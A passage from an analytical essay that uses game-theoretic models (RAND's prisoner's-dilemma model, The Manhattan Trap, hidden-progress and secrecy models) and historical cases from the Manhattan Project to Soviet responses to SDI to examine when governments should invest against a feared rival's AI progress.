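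Investment can also discourage a rival. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) studied a bargaining game in which one side's toughness makes the other tougher if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness on one side makes the other back down. War between nuclear powers would be extremely destructive, so investment that makes war more likely could restrain a rival. But competition over AI mostly takes place well short of war, where disputes do less harm and many governments believe that being first matters a great deal. Under those conditions, investment by one side seems more likely to lead the other to invest too.

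### Two readings of the AI race

People who write about competition in AI often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Others call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. Reassurance can prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but it isn't enough by itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

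Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model that can produce both in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline speed or an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The first gets a payoff *A* and the other a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *S*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

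If *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 25% and the shared cost is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the row country's payoff first in each pair.

| Shared cost of 1 | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Accelerate | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Two rival countries choosing between caution and acceleration face a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival also accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, less than the 6 each would get if both were cautious. These payoffs change if the shared cost is 3.

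| Shared cost of 3 | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerate | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country now does better to answer caution with caution, by 6 to 5, but still does better to answer acceleration with acceleration, by 3 to 1. This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It arises when the shared cost is higher than the expected gain from accelerating before that cost is counted, which is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), or 2 in this example. If the shared cost is lower than that, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

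A country should hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. If the gain is 2, the country needs to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back when the shared cost is 3, but only 33% confident when it is 6. If copying were so quick that coming second was worth 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.5, and even a shared cost of 1 would produce a trust dilemma.

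Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which the countries choose between restraint and acceleration each round until AGI arrives, earning income from their existing AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the countries then care more about the income from continued cooperation. Suppose each country earns 1 a round if both show restraint and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5 and its rival earns nothing. If both threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach, restraint can last even in the prisoner's dilemma above, provided the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%. The threat works only if each country can detect a breach, and it weakens when both believe that AGI is close.

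### What the disagreement turns on

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a more extreme technology, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The usual case for an American race to build ASI rests on the assumptions that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Losing control of a system able to overpower great powers would be terrible, and whoever ran it would have the means to overthrow their own government.

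In their account, a rival may also respond with attack or theft. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps pace while spending little, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to use force. A hedger should consider both possibilities, including the risk that an idea stolen from its own laboratory leads to the breakthrough it fears.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (The paper's table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so they believe that even quite imperfect verification would be enough.

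Katzke and Futerman's 11% figure depends on the payoffs they chose. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 6 and a mutual race 4, the situation would still be a trust dilemma, but a state would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier matters more when states need more confidence, because a little more suspicion may then be enough to make many governments race. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational states could largely trust each other once they had shown that they were rational, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model, perfectly rational players may still all arm.

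They also give an example of a state that fears ASI and builds it anyway. In the example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building carries the smaller risk. Assurance that lowered the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, let the cost of losing control vary. Each of two states either races, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in units of the benefit of winning safely. When the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% under one of the settings they plot. Their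 formulas then give these boundaries for equally capable states:

| Setting | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, skill counts for a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, luck counts for more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, skill counts for a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two boundaries, the states face a trust dilemma and may either race or pause. When one state is ahead, the leader can pause while the laggard races. This happens in the first setting when the lead is moderate and the loss from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6. As in Koubi's model, the laggard is the more dangerous party, but here it competes by taking risks with safety instead of by spending more.

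The three works agree that acceleration is the best reply to acceleration under most of the assumptions they consider, and that a high enough shared cost makes restraint possible. They disagree about how much worse a shared disaster would be than losing to the rival. Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the shared cost open and treat it as independent of the winner's advantage, which they list as a limitation of their model. Katzke and Futerman link the two. They argue that only a sudden leap in capability could give a decisive advantage, and that a sudden leap is also when developers would be most likely to lose control. If they are right, raising the stakes does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, a prisoner's dilemma is impossible once the expected shared cost exceeds half the difference between winning and losing. A 10% chance of a disaster five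 times as bad as losing would reach that level.

But on the realist view of states that Katzke and Futerman adopt, nothing can be five times as bad as losing, because being at an adversary's mercy is already a worst case and human extinction is no worse. To avoid this limit, Roussel and colleagues let a catastrophe be worse than defeat. If the two are equally bad, then under their formula for the first setting, evenly matched states race unless the risk of losing control is about 50%. Katzke and Futerman's arguments from the danger of war and the threat to domestic government do not depend on comparing extinction with defeat. Their argument from loss of control, however, is weaker than it looks for a government that considers defeat the worst thing that could happen.

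Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control over AI as more damaging. They point to warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but signing a declaration requires little of a government. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since President Trump revoked the American executive order they cite in January 2025. None of it shows a government giving up an AI advantage because it feared a shared disaster.

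### Where a hedge fits in these models

None of the three models includes hedging as a separate choice. In each, a country either neglects safety to go faster or holds back, whereas a hedging country might build up chips and researchers while keeping its usual safeguards. The RAND model can include hedging if those chips and researchers let a cautious country respond faster when its rival accelerates. In a hypothetical case, they could raise the cautious country's chance of still being first from 25% to 40%.

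If both countries have such a hedge, the gain from accelerating falls from 2 to 0.8. With a shared loss of 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, in which each country should hold back if it is at least 80% confident that the other will too. The hedges make restraint easier because each country loses less if it holds back and the other accelerates.

If only one country has the hedge, its rival no longer gains by accelerating against it, since that would earn 5.8 instead of 6. But the hedger can still earn 7 by accelerating against its unhedged rival. The rival can expect this, so its best reply is to accelerate too. Each country then gets 5, minus the cost of the hedge for the country that has it.

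## What changes when a rival's progress is hidden

A country's restraint can reassure a rival, and its precautionary investment can provoke one, only if the rival sees it. Governments and companies see a few signs of each other's work, but usually they see nothing, and their own investment then depends on what they infer from that.

### What to believe after finding nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret advanced programme. Its intelligence services would detect such a programme 60% of the time, and they have found nothing. Among 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have a programme, and the services would miss 40 of them. They would also find nothing at the 900 without one. So 40 of the 940 rivals where they find nothing would have a programme, and the chance falls to 4.3%. If the services could detect only 10% of programmes, they would miss 90, and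 the chance would fall only to 90 in 990, or 9.1%.

In general, if the chance beforehand is *q* and monitoring would detect a programme with probability *m*, the chance after finding nothing is

*q* × (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *q* × *m*)

If a secret programme has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough within the year, a 10% chance that one exists gives the 2% in the running example. The $50 billion hedge, which saves 30% of a $10,000 billion loss, then has these values after the services find nothing:

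| Share of programmes the services would detect | Chance of a programme after finding nothing | Value of the hedge (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 60 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 55 |
| 30% | 7.2% | 43 |
| 60% | 4.3% | 26 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 7 |

If the intelligence services find no sign of a rival programme, the government should still buy the hedge unless the services would have detected more than about 18% of such programmes.

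Repeated searches help if each has an independent chance of success. Ten such searches that each detect 10% of programmes would together miss 35% of them. If all ten found nothing, an initial 10% estimate of the chance that a programme exists would fall to 3.7%. But a programme that escapes one search may escape the next for the same reason. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that international safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme until 1991. Inspectors concentrated on sites and materials that governments had declared, so more visits to the same sites would have added little.

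Poor monitoring can also raise *q*. States that want a nuclear weapon choose among hedging, hiding and sprinting based partly on how likely they are to be caught, and Allison and Herzog expect some to move from hedging to hiding when detection weakens. A government with poor monitoring should therefore start from a higher estimate of *q*, as well as give less weight to finding no evidence of a hidden program.

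### How false alarms raise spending

Monitoring can also raise an alarm when a rival has no programme. Suppose the services still detect 60% of real programmes, and the government buys the hedge whenever the chance of a programme exceeds the break-even point of 8.3%.

| Share of harmless rivals that set off an alarm | Chance of a programme after an alarm | Chance after no alarm | Average spending (billion dollars) |
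|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.3% | 3 |
| 5% | 57% | 4.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 25% | 5.3% | 12 |
| 40% | 14% | 6.9% | 21 |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 50 |

If the share of harmless rivals that set off an alarm is 20%, three in four alarms are false. The government is still right to act on each one, because a 25% chance that the rival is dangerous is far above the break-even point. Its average spending is four times what it would be with no false alarms. When that share reaches 60%, alarms are as common among harmless rivals as among dangerous ones, so they carry no information. The government then buys the hedge every time.

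These figures hold only if a hedge bought after an alarm is ready in time. If preparing it takes longer than the response window, the government has to decide before any alarm comes. A false alarm can also start a race, because a harmless rival sees the new spending and does not know that a mistake caused it.

### Why rivals conceal or exaggerate

Rivals influence what others see, and strength is often easy to prove. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives the example of Bismarck, who showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887. If strength is easy to prove, silence should be a sign of weakness, but only when strong actors don't also gain by hiding. In that case, the strongest would reveal their strength, the next strongest would follow so that nobody took them for weak, and eventually only the weakest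 would stay silent.

A leader may hide its progress to avoid provoking a response. In the invented race described earlier, a state that openly moved a step ahead led its rival to spend two and a half times as much. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) adds a military reason: a strong actor that seems weak can gain tactical surprise in a war, even though proving its strength would get it a better deal in bargaining beforehand.

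Weak actors hide their weakness so that others will not take advantage of them, and some also bluff. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account in which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack.

A country can have reason to hide both weakness and growing strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a nation with two possible adversaries. One is inclined to attack if the nation is weak, and the other if it is becoming strong. The nation's best policy can then be ambiguity, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. An AI laboratory that publishes nothing may likewise be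 hiding a lead or the lack of one.

### Races in which progress is private

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each can use its fixed resources to develop the product by an old, slow method or to search for a faster one.

Suppose that, on average, the old method takes 18 years, while the new one takes 10 years to find and then 2 to apply. Both firms start by searching for the new method. If one finds it and the discovery is public, the other has a 10% chance of winning if it switches to the old method and 8.3% if it keeps searching, so it switches. If the discovery is secret, the other firm keeps searching, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 90% to 91.7%.

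The leader could instead patent the method and sell its rival a licence. Kim and Poggi found that, for a range of cases like this one, both firms conceal their discoveries if the prize is large enough and the law gives strong enough protection to a firm that was already using the method in secret. A government that discovers a new AI method would give up no licence fee by concealing it, so it has even more reason to do so. However, the model excludes rivals that give up, and a leader that could make its rival give up would want to publicise its lead.

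The model also shows what a firm should infer when its rival has not finished. As time passes, the rival is more likely to have found the new method. But a rival with the method would probably have finished by now, so the lack of a product is evidence that it doesn't have the method. In the example, the chance that a rival still in the race has the method is 8% after one year, 12% after two and 18% after five, and it never exceeds 20%. This ceiling assumes that outsiders would see a finished product, so it does not hold if a rival can keep a completed AI system secret.

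Firms have more to fear from waiting in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011). Two firms pay a constant cost to do research, and each firm's innovation improves at random moments that only that firm observes. Each decides when to end the race by filing a patent, and the first to file has an advantage. A firm knows only that its rival has not yet filed. As time passes, the rival is more likely to be one improvement away from filing, so each firm becomes willing to file for a less valuable innovation.

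Under the conditions they set, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that a race lasts longer on average when progress is hidden than when it is public. A firm that can see its rival getting close to filing for a patent wants to file first. The rival expects this and wants to file earlier still, so both stop with modest innovations. Secrecy weakens this incentive to file early because neither firm knows when the other is close.

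In the first model, the race ends as soon as the work succeeds, while in the second a firm can keep a valuable innovation secret and try to improve it. AI developers are in the second situation for as long as they can delay releasing a model. Secrecy changes what firms work on in the first model and prolongs their spending in the second. Neither model lets firms change how much they spend each year, so neither can show whether fear leads to larger annual budgets.

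### Secret arming and deterrence by doubt

States may create secrets even when they begin with none. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that choose how much to invest in military capacity, then bargain, and fight if bargaining fails. Neither state has private information at the start, but each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

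*Investing in Failure*, a working paper by Meirowitz and Ramsay, describes models in which war is possible exactly when investment is unpredictable. A small example in the paper shows why investment may be unpredictable. Two states can each accept half of a prize worth 1 or fight over it. A strong state gets 0.7 from fighting a weak one, which gets 0.1, and two strong states that fight get 0.2 each. Weak states accept the split and strong ones refuse it.

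Suppose arming, which makes a state strong, costs 0.15. It gains the state 0.2 against a weak rival but only 0.1 against a strong one. Each state therefore wants to arm if it is sure its rival won't, but not if it is sure its rival will. When both follow the same strategy, each arms half the time, and they fight in 75% of cases. (The paper's final formula for the chance of war actually gives the chance of peace.) The risk is so high because the only settlement on offer is an equal split. Secrecy does not make every state arm in this example, because arming is worth less against a rival that has also armed.

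Baliga and Sjöström found that ambiguity can reduce arming. In their model, a small power decides whether to invest in weapons, and an armed big power then decides whether to attack. Some big powers always attack and some never do, while opportunists attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed. Inspections are cheap and perfectly accurate, but the big power cannot promise to leave a small power alone once inspectors have found it unarmed.

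In a simplified version, 10% of big powers always attack, 50% are opportunists and 40% never attack. The small power loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 50 if it is attacked while armed, and weapons cost 15. If everyone can see whether it is armed, opportunists attack only when it is unarmed. Arming cuts its expected loss from 60 to 5, or 20 including the cost of the weapons, so it always arms.

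If nobody can see the small power's weapons, they no longer change the chance of an attack. They only halve the damage, so they are worth their cost only if an attack is at least 30% likely. The small power therefore arms just often enough to keep the chance of an attack at 30%. It arms less than under disclosure but is worse off, with an expected loss of 30 instead of 20, because some opportunists attack by mistake. In the full model, where investment in weapons can fail, the small power may instead gain from ambiguity.

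A power that has weapons also hides them in this model, because there is a small chance that its leader would share them with terrorists, and revealing them would make the big power more suspicious that it was facing such a leader. The reduction in arming also depends on weapons being expensive enough and on weak powers facing a real threat of attack. AI companies do not threaten each other with attack, so the result applies better to governments, and only to those that fear attack or coercion.

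Openness may instead reduce arming when arming can lead to a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, found that peace prevails when military investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters large shifts in power. When investment can go undetected, a state may try to finish a programme before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

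The appendix formulas in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) also show how a rival adapts to monitoring. Suppose a secret programme costs 10 and brings a gain of 50 if it succeeds unnoticed, and that war would waste 20.

| Share of programmes the observer would detect | Chance that the rival invests | Chance of a programme after finding nothing | Chance of attack after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
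| 10% | 43% | 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 63% | 40% | 50% |
| More than 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Better monitoring makes an observer less likely to attack when it finds nothing, which makes secret investment more attractive to the rival. The rival therefore invests more often, and the chance that it has a programme when the observer finds nothing stays at 40%. The programme stops being worth pursuing only when the chance of detection exceeds 80%. The fall from 10% to 4.3% in the first example therefore holds only if the rival does not respond to the monitoring.

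### Whether secrecy always means more investment

The earlier race between two states also shows that secrecy can either raise or lower spending. If both states know that one is a step ahead, the laggard spends $20.5 billion and the leader $1.4 billion. If the lead is secret and the laggard thinks they are level, the laggard spends only $8.2 billion, and the leader can cut its own spending to $0.9 billion. The laggard makes no special effort to catch up because it doesn't know it is behind, so the leader has less to guard against.

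If the two states are level but each believes the other is a step ahead, each spends $20.5 billion, for a total of $41 billion instead of $16.3 billion. Neither can reassure the other, because neither can prove it has no secret lead.

Doubt alone raises spending less than these mistaken beliefs do. If its rivals behave as before, a state that knows it is equally likely to be level or a step behind spends $13.6 billion, slightly less than the $14.3 billion it would spend on average if it always knew its position. In this example, spending rises sharply only when states systematically overestimate their rivals.

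Hidden progress therefore does not always lead to more investment, but it should in some circumstances. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model of an arms race with hidden intentions shows that even well-founded doubt can make everyone arm if being caught unprepared would be harmful enough. Secrecy is more likely to reduce investment when nobody suspects the leader, or when doubt, rather than weapons, deters attack. None of these models includes a disaster that would harm both sides, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider in their work on information and safety.

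### Existence, progress and intentions

An actor may not know whether a rival has a programme, how advanced it is, or what the rival intends. Spending that helps with one of these unknowns may not help with the others.

Better detection is the most direct response to doubt about whether a rival programme exists. Until detection improves, cheap latent capability is easier to justify than a full programme, because the rival programme may not exist. Fear of a hidden rival need not grow steadily over time. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, rivals enter at secret times and reveal themselves only when they make the move that ends the game, and competitive pressure does not move in a single direction over time.

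A hedger that is certain a rival's programme exists may still not know how far it has fallen behind. In Kim and Poggi's model, learning that a rival has found a faster method changes which method the other firm should use. Intelligence about a rival's methods can therefore help the hedger divide its research budget better, even if the total stays the same. Without that intelligence, the hedger can try to reproduce what the rival might have achieved, which helps it judge how hard the work is and shortens the time it would need to catch up.

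A rival's intentions are the hardest thing to observe. The inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 model can establish whether a country is armed but not whether its leader would share the weapons. Similarly, more satellites or spies in data centres might reveal exactly what a rival can do but not what it plans to do. When intentions are uncertain, it is more useful to have defences that work whatever the rival wants and commitments that it would lose a lot by breaking.

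### Planning for the worst

Defence planners often respond to this uncertainty by assuming that the programme exists, is well advanced and has a hostile owner. American planners did much the same during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

There are good arguments for investing even when the evidence suggests that a rival has no secret programme. A rival that is hiding one will try to make the evidence look reassuring, so an estimate based on that evidence may be too low. The rival's intentions can also change faster than a hedger can build data centres or train researchers. Finally, failing to hedge can be the more expensive mistake. In the running example, buying the hedge wastes $50 billion if there is no secret programme, while going without it gives up protection worth $600 billion if there is one.

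But the basic rule already accounts for this inequality. Under it, the hedge is justified when the chance of a programme is only 8.3%, so a planner who then treats the programme as certain counts the same danger twice. If the true chance is 10%, that planner would pay up to $600 billion for protection worth $60 billion. Pessimistic assumptions also multiply together, so doubling the chance that a programme exists, its chance of success and the loss it would cause raises the hedge's estimated value eightfold, even though each assumption looks only moderately cautious.

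Worst-case planning does the most harm when both sides do it, as when two states are equally advanced but each assumes it is behind. If planners always assume the worst, nothing they observe can lower their estimate of a rival's progress. Holding back then does nothing to reassure the other side, so a rival loses one of its main reasons to do it.

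## Six historical cases of investment against a feared rival

Governments have often spent heavily because they feared a rival's technology, and historians can sometimes compare that fear with what the rival actually had. Each of the six cases below covers what a government feared and knew, how broad and costly its response was, what the rival had, when the truth came out, and whether the spending then stopped.

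### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only the year before. Over the next three years the Americans learned very little about the German work. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime research, told Roosevelt that he did not know where the race stood and that Germany might well be ahead.

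A bomb needed either plutonium, which a reactor can produce, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is hard to separate from the common one. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes how American scientists came to pursue several methods at once. In 1941 a British committee recommended only gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a very fine barrier, and dismissed four other methods, including plutonium. By May 1942 the Americans were considering gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, Bush's deputy, could either back all four, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or choose one that might produce no bomb. The responsible committee could not tell which method was most promising, so it recommended all four.

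In November 1942 the project dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept breaking. The project's scientific leaders had also considered putting all their money into the electromagnetic method, which was then ahead, but Conant talked them out of it.

Up to this point the project resembled Nelson's parallel research, in which competing designs go through a cheap early stage together. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* lists small early contracts, such as $305,000 for the University of California and $140,925 for Princeton. But the war left no time to finish testing before construction began, so the Army built full-size plants for several methods without knowing which would work. By the end of 1945 the gaseous diffusion plant had cost $512 million, the electromagnetic plant $478 million and the plutonium works at Hanford $390 million. In November 1941 an American committee had estimated that separating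 enough uranium would cost $50–100 million, but it ended up costing about $1 billion. The whole project cost nearly $2 billion.

Pursuing several methods helped because more than one contributed to the bombs, whereas in the theory of parallel research only the best method goes forward. In 1945 the uranium plants worked in series, each enriching material for the next, and together they supplied the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which the British committee had dismissed.

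Germany had no comparable project. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on histories of the bomb, the German leadership decided against one in June 1942. A bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and would have diverted scarce materials and workers from other weapons. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

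The Americans learned this through Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize documents, materials and scientists. In the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, recalls that papers captured at Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no atomic weapons. The papers were captured eight months before the first American test and more than two years after the German decision.

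Spending on the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The plants were largely complete by then, the war with Japan continued, and the bomb now had purposes unrelated to Germany. In July 1945 seventy scientists signed a petition that recalled the original aim of defending against Germany and urged restraint in using the bomb on Japan, but it did not change the decision.

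*Are you really in a race?* calls the project a mistake because there was no race. Germany was indeed not racing, but that does not show that the investment was wrong in 1942. The United States spent roughly $300 billion on the Second World War. Suppose a German monopoly of the bomb would have cost it another $300 billion, and that having its own bomb would have saved half of that. The $2 billion was then worth spending if the chance of a German bomb was above 1.3%, and nobody in 1942 had evidence that it was lower. The stronger criticism is that the Americans began looking seriously for evidence late. They committed themselves to all four methods in 1942, but put one officer in charge of atomic intelligence only in the summer of 1943.

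The essay also argues that the project brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, and that spies inside it let the Soviet Union catch up in four years. The first claim is speculative because it depends on what a peacetime government would have paid for. The second is better supported, and the spying is an example of the theft that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

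After 1945 the United States feared the end of its monopoly, but it did not expect this to happen soon. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, reports that American intelligence, scientists and political leaders broadly agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, almost four years earlier. (Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more. American agencies produced several estimates with different dates.)

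An American intelligence estimate of July 1949 gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one that August, less than a year before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. A hedge is meant for the early end of such a range, so the most probable date alone is not much use in deciding whether to buy one.

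Houghton asks why American atomic intelligence failed against the Soviet Union after succeeding against Germany. During the war, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, controlled how the intelligence was collected and analysed, and had the standing to make leaders accept its conclusions. After the war, the government dismantled much of his organisation and scattered the work among several agencies. Their analysts had little information from the Soviet Union, so they estimated Soviet progress from how long the work had taken in America and Germany. Because leaders concluded that there was no immediate threat, they saw no hurry to improve the intelligence, and the estimates stayed poor.

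Better organisation would probably have helped, but dating the progress of an undefeated enemy is also much harder than finding that a defeated one had no programme. Goudsmit thought Alsos succeeded only because its members reached the right places before anyone could remove or tamper with the evidence. An army had opened the way for them, and no army was going to open the way to Soviet laboratories.

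American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced the test in September 1949. Four months later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. American military spending then rose steeply, but the Korean War began in June 1950, and nobody can cleanly separate the test's effect on spending from the war's.

After the first American test showed that an atomic bomb could work, the Soviet Union took 49 months to test its own, with the help of stolen designs. The United States had expected this to take longer, so it had overestimated the value of its lead.

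### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. *"Sputnik-like" Events* (Lehman, 2016) points out that experts had expected the launch, Moscow had announced its plans, and the satellite had no immediate military use. The public was alarmed because the American government had led people to expect that America would be first. The Soviet Union launched a second satellite, carrying a dog, in November, and the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad in December.

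The United States launched its own satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. It could do so because the Army had quietly kept its launch programme alive, disobeying Washington's order to stop in favour of the Navy's rocket. The programme was the kind of cheap option that a broad portfolio is meant to keep open, although Washington had planned to concentrate on one rocket.

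The wider response to Sputnik spanned science, education and defense. Within about a year, the government created DARPA, then called ARPA, and the space agency NASA, and passed a law to fund science education. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, rose by 271% in one year. The Navy accelerated its Polaris missile submarines, and the Air Force built early-warning radars. Lehman also notes that the American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, though Sputnik was only one cause.

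The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead, and Americans feared that intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) could destroy their bombers on the ground before they could retaliate. *Are you really in a race?* summarises the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on this problem at RAND. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands later in the decade. In American politics the expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap".

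Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up. Ellsberg writes that by 1961 American intelligence had found four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The official estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still fewer than the United States had. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged Americans to overestimate his force by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He wanted the Soviet Union to look strong, but his bluff helped to justify an American build-up that left it further behind.

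In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that the government knew the truth. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines with Polaris missiles, partly because the orders and the political promises predated the new estimate. Officials also valued missiles that could survive an attack, which was a reason to buy Polaris however many missiles the Soviets had.

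The United States caught up fairly quickly even in the technology itself. The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM successfully in August 1957, and the United States did so fifteen months later, in November 1958. American planners feared that the Soviet Union would deploy missiles quickly, which might have given it a dangerous advantage. It did not, so it gained little from testing first.

### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention

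In the next case, the Soviet government overestimated its rival. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stock. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of such weapons but had no inspection regime, so a government that doubted the American announcement had no way to check it.

*Are you really in a race?* reports that Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. Partly for this reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which was founded in the early 1970s and looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Ministry of Defence also ran its own institutes. The programme employed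 tens of thousands of people, but there is no reliable figure for its total cost.

Fear of American cheating was probably not the only motive. Lehman notes that Stalin's purges and the official rejection of genetics under Trofim Lysenko had left Soviet microbiology weak. Leading biologists wanted to rebuild their field and could use military funding to do it. Belief in a secret American programme suited both the scientists who wanted the money and the officers who wanted the weapons, so their statements of that belief do not prove that it drove the decision.

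The people running the Soviet programme took about twenty years to learn that the United States had no offensive programme. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that a tour of American sites in December 1991 convinced him of this. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet violation and ordered the work to end, though outsiders have never been able to inspect the military institutes.

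Nixon's decision was genuine, public and hard to reverse, but it did not reassure the Soviet Union, which could not verify it. Soviet officials, who planned to break the treaty themselves, may also have assumed that the Americans would do the same.

### Soviet answers to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into defences, some of them based in space, that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that these defences would prevent them from retaliating with their surviving missiles after an American first strike. Some American writers later credited SDI with forcing the Soviet Union into an arms race it could not afford and so helping to end the Cold War.

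Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* tests that account against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet government set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, which concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union's own laser programme for missile defence had ended in failure in 1978.

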